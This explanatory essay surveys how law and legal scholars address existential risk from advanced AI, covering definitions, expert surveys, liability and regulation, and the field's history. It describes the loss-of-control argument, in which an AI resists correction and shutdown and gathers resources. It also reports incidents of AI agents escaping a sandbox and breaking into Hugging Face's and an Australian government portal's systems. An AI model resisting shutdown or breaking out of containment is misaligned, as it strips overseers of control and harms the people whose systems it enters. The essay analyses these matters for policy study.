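# How law and legal scholars are beginning to address existential risk from advanced AI

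## What existential risk from AI means and how law deals with danger

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that very capable AI systems kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently without power over their own future. Versions of the idea go back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good described a machine able to design better machines than itself. It entered mainstream politics in 2023, the year hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

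Legislators and legal scholars have begun to work out what law could do about existential risk from AI. They can draw on how states have regulated explosives, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for generations. But those dangers have always left survivors who can count the dead, sue the company and rewrite the rules, and many legal tools depend on someone being left to do this.

### The terms

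Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and none is settled in law. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the term for systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as people do. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) adopt the stricter definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most or all tasks. They add that the term does not imply that a system is conscious. A statute that attached a duty to "AGI" could therefore start to apply years earlier or later depending on which definition it used.

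Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically important activity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction. An engineered virus that killed one person in ten, or some 800 million people, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors would still have farms, courts and parliaments and could rebuild. An existential disaster could happen without any deaths if AI systems came to run every army, economy and government and people could never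 take back control.

Many writers ignore the distinction. Swoboda and colleagues found people on both sides of the debate, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose keeping "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the argument is about extinction. The wider sense, which they trace to the philosopher Toby Ord, also covers civilizational collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia. The choice matters to lawyers because statutes tend to define catastrophe by deaths or financial losses, and humanity might lose control over its future without either.

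### Three routes to disaster

Deliberate misuse is the simplest route to describe: a terrorist group, a state or one angry person uses AI to do something terrible that was previously beyond them. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and used it to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. Language models can also give amateurs expert knowledge about pathogens, while gene synthesis keeps getting cheaper. Someone still has to make and spread the weapon, and killing everyone is even harder, so misuse is more likely to cause catastrophe than extinction. A regime that used AI to make its rule permanent would be an exception, and Barnett and Scher count that kind of lock-in among the dangers.

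Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument in steps. Developers can't fully specify what they want, so a system may pursue something a little different, as King Midas got the golden touch he wished for and then could not eat. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep running, gather resources and protect the goal itself, because a system that is switched off achieves nothing. If the system can also improve its own design, each improvement may make the next one easier, until its abilities are far beyond those of its developers. When the developers notice the fault and try to fix it, the system resists, and by then it is better than they are at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses. Nobody needs to intend harm in this scenario, which makes it awkward for courts used to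 looking for a culprit.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions hand more of their decisions to AI, without any rebellion or single disaster. A bank might hand its lending decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, a ministry might do the same with benefit claims, and an army with targeting. Each handover is legal and saves money. After enough of them, governments and companies no longer need people much as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and people lose the leverage that made those institutions attend to them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who locate the danger in "complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each drifting away from human influence. A legal duty that arises only after an accident would not apply to this process.

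Loss of control is the most prominent of these in the literature and also the most disputed. Barnett and Scher think it is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024 and said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) doubts the self-improvement step, arguing that programs that discover better algorithms or rewrite their own code do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. That seems right, but the argument for loss of control can hold without such an acceleration, since systems that passed human ability slowly might still be hard to correct.

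### What experts estimate

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. This is a view about policy. The survey that people usually cite for the probability of extinction is three years old.

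In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance of future progress in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

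The same survey yields different estimates depending on the question and on whether one uses the mean or the median. Salib and Goldstein report 19%, for a question about losing control of advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%, for extinction within a hundred years. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, prefers medians, and its *FAQ* gives 5% for three of the four question wordings and 10% for the other.

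Some of those invited objected to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought they took the doomer's point of view for granted. AI Impacts replies that every respondent who finished the survey answered two differently worded questions about extinction or something close to it, with similar results. This addresses the worry that one odd phrase produced the number, but it doesn't really address Dietterich's complaint, because all the wordings ask about such outcomes and the results leave out people who declined to answer. About 20,000 researchers were invited, and roughly one in seven took part.

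The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when organisers put nearly the same question to a self-selected audience at Harvard. In a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) dates to the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks than benefits. The two researcher surveys don't strictly conflict, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of existential catastrophe.

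Skill at forecasting does not settle the matter either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 subject experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, debate for months. Hadshar and the institute report that the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%. They defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

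Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe of the same size. The median expert gave it a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. The same panel gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The two risks pose very different problems for legislators.

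Individual estimates are useful mainly as illustration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from above 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun), and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Klainerman cites an OpenAI researcher's estimate of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and another researcher's estimate of about 50% with no date. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among people, though the models were probably repeating published polls.

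The event has never happened, so none of these estimates measures a frequency. The surveys show that half of a large group of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or higher, but nobody has found a way to show which of the rival estimates is right. How lawmakers should use these estimates is a separate, hard question.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

AI has advanced a long way since the 2023 respondents gave their views. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they want the US government to support international tools for slowing down. One signatory, the computer scientist Dawn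 Song, says that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

Mathematics is changing as well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with a collection of manuscripts, which Klainerman cites in an essay on whether AI will make mathematicians obsolete.

Opinions differ on how far away AGI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts on the institute's panel expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. Others are much more worried about the next few years, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

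### The law's basic tools

Ex ante rules are legal duties that apply before any harm occurs. To protect a town from a chlorine leak at a nearby chemical plant, for example, a government can require a permit, send inspectors or make the owner plan for a leak. In the United States, a plant that holds more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a single process must work out its worst-case release and file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The cut-off limits this duty to larger users. Some AI laws similarly use a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training above which a duty applies.

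The government can also wait until harm occurs and rely on ex post liability. If chlorine escapes, the neighbours sue, and the company pays for their injuries. Under a negligence rule, the neighbours have to prove that the company took too little care. Under strict liability, which many courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities, they only have to prove that the activity caused the harm. Liability is attractive because no official needs to know which valve or alarm is right. The company knows its own plant best, and the prospect of a huge bill gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

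Liability becomes less attractive as the potential harm grows. A company worth $50 million has no more to lose from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay what a court could award. Extinction is the extreme case. Salib and Goldstein observe that if people and AI systems agreed not to destroy each other, a breach would leave no one to sue. Any claim for damages after extinction would have the same problem, although liability could still help with the smaller accidents that come first.

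Ex ante rules can be statutes passed by a legislature or regulations written by an agency. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to list at least 100 dangerous substances and write rules for preventing accidents. The EPA then wrote the detailed requirements and finished the main rule six years later. An agency can hire chemists and revise a number without a new vote in Congress, but it has only the powers that the statute gives it, and a court can strike down a rule that goes further. AI changes so fast that a number in a statute may be out of date before the legislature amends it, but an agency with broad powers may also take years to use them.

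Finally, the plant's owner may promise more than the law demands. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies drew up their own safety code, Responsible Care. Companies can adopt such voluntary commitments quickly and draw on what the industry's engineers know. Breaking a commitment brings no fine in itself, and the company can usually drop it when it becomes expensive. The commitment can still have some indirect legal force, because a false public promise may count as deception under consumer law, and a court may treat an industry code as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

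Access to AI models has already been restricted both voluntarily and by law. Anthropic chose to withhold a model called Mythos and could have reversed that decision at any time. It had no such choice later, when the US government issued an export-control directive. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the directive, issued on June 12, 2026, suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

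## What legal scholars have written about it

Before 2023, only a few legal writers had considered AI as a threat to human survival, and some raised the subject mainly to dismiss it. Since then a small group of law professors, most of them American, has tried to turn the subject into a field with its own research agenda, centre and teaching materials. Serious articles now address some of the questions they posed, but others have had almost no attention.

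### Early writers

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He wanted lawyers and officials to think systematically about disasters that are very unlikely but could kill nearly everyone, such as an asteroid strike or a physics experiment gone wrong. He included superintelligent machines, but they were not his main concern. The book made extinction a topic in legal scholarship but did not start a literature on AI. In *Accelerating AI*, the Northwestern University law professor McGinnis (2010) remarked in a footnote that AI had "not bulked large in legal scholarship". The one article he cited, from 1992, was about whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

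McGinnis thought machines with general human abilities were quite plausible, and he expected computer hardware to match the human brain between 2025 and 2030. He still called the fear of extinction "overblown". He argued that evolution made animals put themselves first because those that did so left more offspring. AI has no such history, so he thought people who expect it to grab power were projecting human nature onto it. He worried more that a machine indifferent to human welfare could hurt people while solving some other problem. But he thought indifference was much easier to fix than malice, because programmers could make the machine weigh human values.

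A lot depends on that last step. People who warn about losing control of AI usually argue that this step is the difficult one, and McGinnis said little about how to do it. He conceded that the government had no clear definition of "friendly AI", his term for AI that would not use its autonomy to endanger people. He concluded that the government should fund research into friendly AI, through panels of scientists like those that award medical grants, and should not try to regulate.

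He also thought a ban would fail, because states would not give up a military advantage and inspectors could not verify a treaty when AI research "can be done in a garage". He dismissed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that researchers take a kind of Hippocratic oath, expecting many to refuse it and others to ignore it. His point about military incentives is as strong as ever. His point about verification is weaker now, since training a frontier model takes large data centres that inspectors could at least find, although people can still work on better algorithms almost anywhere.

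Calo (2017), a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* as a primer for lawmakers, who had by then started to pay attention to AI. He told them to focus on justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and lost jobs. About four pages at the end deal with what he called the "oddly tenacious and prevalent fear" that AI threatens humanity's existence. He granted that this concern, "if true, would seem to dwarf all other policy concerns".

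Calo set the existential risk argument aside because he did not think it was true. In a line that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society quotes, he found nothing in the current literature to suggest that AI could model "the intelligence of a lower mammal in full". He also wrote, in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over The Earth*, that the warnings came "almost exclusively" from people with no formal training in the field, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom. That claim was already debatable in 2017, because Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been giving similar warnings for several years. It became untenable in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists signed the statement on extinction. In a later op-ed for the magazine Undark, Calo reached the same conclusion for a different reason. He argued that putting a speculative risk of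 annihilation first distracts from AI's near-term harms, an objection that doesn't depend on who is giving the warnings.

A year after Calo's primer, Haney (2018) made the opposite complaint in *The Perils & Promises of Artificial General Intelligence*. He called AGI "the greatest existential threat humanity faces" and wrote that legal arguments for regulating AI "generally ignore or dismiss" it. That description fits Calo's primer well. Haney, an independent author, defined AGI as AI capable of achieving any goal, which is an unusually demanding definition. He wanted legislators to look closely at deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, because many AI researchers saw it as a direct path to AGI. He noted that legal scholars had not yet examined the method.

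### Attempts to found a field

The first organised attempt started with students at Harvard Law School. According to its launch post, *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, the idea came from an effective altruism group there in autumn 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided two rounds of funding. The founders wanted to create a discipline, "legal priorities research", in which scholars would first work out which problems legal research ought to address and then do that research.

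The founders drew on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. This led them to focus on advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and institutional design. In January 2021 Christoph Winter and nine co-authors published the project's agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*. Its abstract, reprinted on the legal research blog beSpacific, keeps AI, synthetic biology and institutional design as focus areas, drops climate change, adds research on research itself, and names space governance and animal law as areas for later.

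A tax lawyer had to accept a philosophical argument about future generations to see why this broad agenda placed AI near the top. That argument was probably unnecessary for AI, since a serious chance of killing everyone now alive is reason enough to work on it. The project later narrowed its scope and became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. In 2023 Matthijs Maas wrote a literature review for it, *Advanced AI Governance*, which distinguishes work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and work that recommends policies. The review covers a field much wider than law, including many reports from think tanks and technical researchers.

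In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists held a workshop in San Francisco at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind that year's statement on extinction risk from AI. The workshop led to *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, an article by eight legal academics (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). They wrote in March 2024 that work on AI safety "is only just beginning". They also announced a new Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could discuss drafts and exchange ideas, and said the Center for AI Safety had offered computing power to legal scholars who needed it.

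Arbel and colleagues begin their case for involving lawyers with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. They call it another version of the principal-agent problem, which lawyers know well. A company that hires a manager can't write down everything it wants, and the manager knows more about the work than the shareholders do. The law responds with duties of loyalty and disclosure, damages, and the power to dismiss. This is a good reason to think lawyers can help, but many of these tools work because managers fear losing their money, job or liberty, and nobody knows whether similar threats would deter a very capable AI system.

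Unlike their predecessors, the eight authors write about "societal-scale risks" and never use the word "existential" in the article. They define safety concerns as the potential for large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", which includes bioterrorism, mass surveillance and totalitarianism. A scholar who thinks extinction is far-fetched could work on most of this. The drawback is that the agenda doesn't separate problems peculiar to extinction, such as having no one left to sue, from problems that any large disaster would raise.

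### The open questions of 2024

The list has ten background questions and 54 more in eleven areas of law. One background question is whether regulators should focus on the engineer, the company or the system. Among the areas of law, constitutional and administrative law has the most questions, with nine, and environmental law has two.

Several of the questions are about whether existing law would hinder a government or company that wanted to stop. Arbel and colleagues ask whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking". The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. If a model is worth billions of dollars, an official who orders the company to switch it off might leave the government owing that much. Courts have long excused officials who destroyed a house to stop a spreading fire, but those officials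 were responding to a danger everyone could see. An official ordering a shutdown might have only a worrying test result as evidence.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to pause AI development looks a lot like a cartel. If three AI companies agree not to release more powerful models for six months, competitors are jointly restricting what they sell, and customers may pay more as a result. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies might therefore need explicit government permission to coordinate, or a government order that applies to all of them.

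Other questions are about who should answer for harm that no person chose. In private law, the authors ask who should pay when an AI system with no human user injures someone. The candidates include the company that trained the system, the one that set it running and the one that rented out the computers, and each can argue that the others are responsible. Environmental law offers a partial model, because US law makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay for the clean-up even if they were careful. If an AI system ran a chemical plant and poisoned a river, a court would have to decide whether the system's developer counted as an operator.

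Criminal law is hard to apply to autonomous systems because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Legal scholars have asked what laws should govern crimes by these systems. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines hacking law, which assumes that a human intended the break-in. AI agents are now testing that assumption. If an engineer tells an agent to finish a task and the agent breaks into another company's servers to do it, a prosecutor may find that the engineer never intended a break-in and that the agent had no intent the law recognises. Sokhansanj thinks Congress may need to act.

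A similar gap appears between states. In discussing national security law, the authors ask when an AI system acting on another country's territory violates its sovereignty, and when a government is responsible for what the system does. A state is generally responsible for its own agencies and for people acting on its instructions or under its control. An AI agent that acts abroad on its own fits neither category. A mild case has already occurred. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. OpenAI is a private company, so Australia would struggle to treat the intrusion as an act of the United States.

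One question in international law is what human rights law can do to prevent large-scale harm from AI. States have a duty to protect life, and the European Court of Human Rights has found governments at fault for failing to protect people from dangerous industrial sites, usually after someone had died. Someone suing over a future loss of control over AI would have to persuade a court that they were a victim of something that had not happened and would threaten everyone equally.

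The authors also ask how the law shapes what companies want to do in the first place:

- In corporate law, they ask how limited liability affects the release of dangerous AI. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however large the disaster, but they keep their share of the profits if all goes well. This makes a gamble more attractive to them than it is to everyone else.
- In tax law, they ask how to tax AI developers so that development goes at a desirable pace. A tax on computation, for example, would make every large training run more expensive without requiring an official to decide which runs are dangerous. It would do little to slow a company that expected to dominate the world economy by getting there first.
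- In intellectual property law, they ask how far AI companies should enjoy trade secret protection. A company that discovers a better way to control its models may prefer to keep it from competitors, whose models then stay less safe. But forcing companies to publish everything could help people who want to misuse the technology.

The authors discuss regulatory capture under political economy. Capture occurs when an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to supervise. The usual remedy is to give the agency its own experts. That is harder for frontier AI than for most industries, because the companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models and pay them far more than a government could.

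### From a list to a literature

Nobody appears to have published a count of law review articles on existential risk from AI, so claims that the literature is booming or barely exists rest on impressions. Deciding what to count would also be hard. A search for "existential" would include Calo's dismissal but miss the 2024 agenda, and a search for "AI safety" would include articles about self-driving cars.

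Existing work is uneven and is strongest in private law, where Gabriel Weil has written at length on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the 2024 agenda, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued for giving AI systems some legal rights. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have written on designing AI agents to obey the law. Noam Kolt, who also co-wrote the agenda, published *Algorithmic Black Swans*, on how regulators could prepare for rare but enormous harms. Chinmayi Sharma, another co-author of the agenda, revived the idea of an oath in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, but she proposes backing it with professional licensing and malpractice liability, which addresses McGinnis's worry that scientists would ignore a promise. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel have proposed tax credits and penalties to encourage safer development.

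At least one substantial paper on antitrust predates the agenda. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines how competition law might apply to AI companies that cooperate on safety. There seems to be almost nothing comparable on environmental law, patents or trade secrets. Many scholars write about data centres' energy use or copyright in training data, but they rarely connect either subject to catastrophe.

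Many of the same names recur, which suggests that the field is still small. With encouragement from the Legal Priorities Project, Kevin Frazier, also one of the eight, put together Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, a free 16-week course that other professors can adapt. Students write a policy memo to a real official and analyse particular threats. Frazier says the course's purposes include "field building" and more legal scholarship on AI safety. Arbel and Salib gave students a general introduction at Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), a lunch talk that September. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), Harvard's internet research institute, lists a talk by Weil on tort law the following February.

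More established scholars have also taken up the subject. In autumn 2025 Lawrence Lessig, one of the founders of internet law, and Jack Goldsmith, a leading scholar of national security law, taught a Harvard course called Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies. Jonathan Zittrain helped plan it, and Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, taught several classes. In Harvard Law Today's *We don't know what the risks are*, Lessig distinguishes "bad man" threats (misuse) from the "runaway threat" (loss of control). He thinks AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, partly because private companies as well as states are developing it, and he says "we're not ready".

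Lessig and Goldsmith organised the course around cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance, and officials' powers to prepare for and respond to a crisis. The attention to emergency powers is a useful addition to the 2024 agenda, where they come up mainly in the question about takings. An official facing a runaway system would need to know within hours who may order a data centre to shut down, and an article on liability would be little help. A course does not replace a body of research, however, and Zittrain told Harvard Law Today that many of the hardest questions about AI "aren't owned by anyone right now", including who should bear risks that can affect everyone.

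Legal scholars got an actual case to argue about in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. LawAI puts the number of agents at 700. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, and LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a discussion of how policymakers might respond. LawAI has also published a proposal for using trade to get a deal with China on slowing AI development, which addresses the 2024 agenda's question about international races.

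Scholars disagree about what the breach means. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, denies that the real lesson is that AI went rogue. She blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Her warning deserves attention because a company can present a security failure as proof of how powerful its product is. But the danger could be real too, and a system that gets out of its test environment is a legal problem whether or not it is called rogue. Lawyers can learn more from the breach about accidents than about extinction, because an identifiable company was behind it and the victim could complain.

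In early November 2026, scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the breach revealed about how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). Later that month, Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that US states have an opportunity, and even a moral duty, to protect people from AI unless Congress acts.

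## Why the legal academy came to it late

Legal scholars had plenty of warning about existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early paper on the subject in 2002, and Richard Posner published a book on catastrophe in 2004. Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School wrote two more books on worst-case disasters, in 2007 and 2021. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) calls Posner and Sunstein the two most cited scholars in American legal academia, and notes that neither connected these books to the research on existential risk.

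Nobody seems to have asked law professors directly why they left the subject alone. Half a dozen reasons are plausible, and court decisions, surveys and dates provide a rough check on each.

### Extinction leaves no case to study

Lawyers learn their subject from decided cases, and a case needs someone to blame and someone who has suffered harm or soon will. With extinction, there has never been either. In a comment on *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), an essay on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, an anonymous reader called law "a fundamentally retrospective discipline" and thought that anyone who could apply it to future events was a clairvoyant, not a jurist.

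American courts often behave as if this were true. Bliss cites *Juliana v. United States*, in which 21 young people sued the federal government over climate change. In 2020 an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. The judges accepted that climate change was hurting some of them, but did not think a court had the power to fix it. Someone suing over the risk of extinction from AI would struggle even to convince judges that they were being harmed.

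Criminal law more often addresses harm that hasn't happened. In the podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (Hear This Idea, 2021), Winter, the project's founder, gives the example of arson. A person who sets fire to a house with a stranger inside may get a heavier sentence even if the stranger escapes unhurt, and may be punished for the danger even if the house turns out to be empty. Winter thinks similar reasoning could apply to a company that develops transformative AI without making sure it won't go horribly wrong. This is harder to apply to AI because the danger of a house fire is well understood, while experts' estimates of the danger from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty.

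Some courts have also acted on climate change before its worst effects arrive. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life. Two years later Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the national climate law because it postponed so many of the emissions cuts that it threatened people's future freedom. Drigo (2024), in *Future Generations in Climate Litigation*, sees cases like these as an attempt to extend the period of time that law treats as relevant. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may go further. In March 2026 Verfassungsblog described a pending advisory opinion there on whether human rights law can protect future generations from climate harm.

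Nuclear law deals with even longer periods. After a court rejected a 10,000-year safety standard for the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the EPA issued a million-year standard in 2008. Judges have also considered the end of civilization. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

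So lawyers can work on a disaster that has not happened, but in climate and nuclear law they had smaller harms to start from. The climate plaintiffs were alive and could point to measured warming. Nuclear lawyers had Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of data on radiation. Until very recently, a lawyer worried about losing control of AI had only thought experiments and laboratory tests. The legal academy probably came to the subject late more because there had been no related accidents than because there had been no extinction.

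### Doubts about whether law could help

Perhaps scholars stayed away because they thought law would be useless. Some evidence on this comes from *Protecting Future Generations*, a 2021 working paper for which Winter and the cognitive scientist Eric Martínez surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. According to Harris's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, 88.6% of them were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal.

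One question was whether there are predictable, feasible legal ways to influence the future more than 100 years from now. For law in general, 74.5% agreed. The Environmental Law Institute gives the results for particular problems:

| Problem | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 84% |
| Animal welfare | 78% |
| Space governance | 74% |
| Global poverty | 74% |
| Nuclear war | 66% |
| Synthetic biology and biological risks | 65% |
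| Artificial intelligence | 56% |

AI scored lowest, but a majority still thought law could do something about it, so pessimism can't explain why almost nobody wrote on the subject. Winter suggested in the interview that climate change scored highly because people know much more about how to limit it than about how to solve the alignment problem. That is plausible, but nuclear war also scored 18 points below climate change, even though lawyers have worked on nuclear treaties for decades, and AI scored only ten points below nuclear war.

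The exact numbers are not very reliable. Environmental law scored 86%, well above law as a whole, which is inconsistent because any mechanism in environmental law is also a legal mechanism. Winter and Martínez suspect the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific possibility to be more likely than the general one that includes it. The question also fits AI badly, because a professor who feared disaster within ten years, and thought licensing might prevent it, still had to answer about the year 2121.

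The respondents were less troubled than American courts by the absence of a living victim. 68% saw a reasonable basis in existing legal doctrine for giving standing to people who will be alive within the next 100 years, and 51% for people who will live after that. Harris says no court has given future people standing, but the Environmental Law Institute counts a few cases, including one from the 1990s in which Filipino children sued over logging on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. Because living children brought that case, the court did not have to decide whether unborn people could have sued alone.

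### The pull of established fields

An ambitious young scholar has good reason to choose a topic that hiring committees recognise. In *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, Martínez and Tobia (2023) asked American law professors which areas are central to the academy and which should be. In the summer of 2021 they emailed 3,246 professors at 50 leading law schools, of whom 555 took part, and another 112 people joined through a public link. Each participant rated 25 areas, from a list of 104, on a scale from 0 to 10. Constitutional law scored 9.39 for current centrality and admiralty law 1.06. Only 23 of the 104 areas scored five or higher.

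The professors also chose their own specialisms from a list that did not include AI. About one in ten chose law and technology, nearly as many as chose torts and twice as many as chose environmental law. Technology law was one of 29 areas they thought should be significantly more central than they were.

On these figures, law schools had enough technology lawyers to write about human extinction, but they were mostly working on other things, such as privacy, discrimination and self-driving cars. Environmental lawyers built up a large literature on climate change with half as many specialists.

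The survey suggests how a subject without specialists can remain without them. Professors rated how central each area of law should be, giving their own specialisms an average of 7.78 and other areas 5.86. A topic that nobody specialises in lacks this support from its own specialists. Academics can also agree that a topic matters without anyone choosing to work on it. Three-quarters of the academics in Winter and Martínez's survey thought law could influence the long-term future of space governance, yet none of the American professors listed aviation and space law as a specialism.

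### Longtermism and its money

Much of the early legal work on existential risk came from people who had started with longtermism, whose concern for people who don't exist yet may have put other lawyers off. Bliss, who teaches law at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 people and observed the Legal Priorities Project from inside. He found a style of lawyering unlike most legal activism. Civil rights lawyers, for example, usually begin with a community that has a grievance. The advocates Bliss studied first compared problems, using formal procedures meant to counter their own biases, and then chose the goals and strategies they expected to have the most impact.

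This approach makes it hard to hold lawyers accountable. A tenants' group can complain to a lawyer who misrepresents it, but future generations can't, because there is "no time travel", as one of Bliss's interviewees put it. Another described lawmakers who asked how they could think about existential risk with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged to spend much of his fortune, once valued at $29 billion, on reducing existential risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. Bliss writes that criticism of the movement intensified after this, including the complaint that it draws attention away from present injustices.

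A few months before the collapse, Verfassungsblog hosted a debate on longtermism and law, in which Martínez and Winter argued that most people already accept the basic idea. They had asked legal academics and about 1,000 American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. Both sets of respondents wanted roughly two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law provides. Martínez and Winter called this a "democratic mandate". According to another post in the debate, 81 of 196 national constitutions mention future generations.

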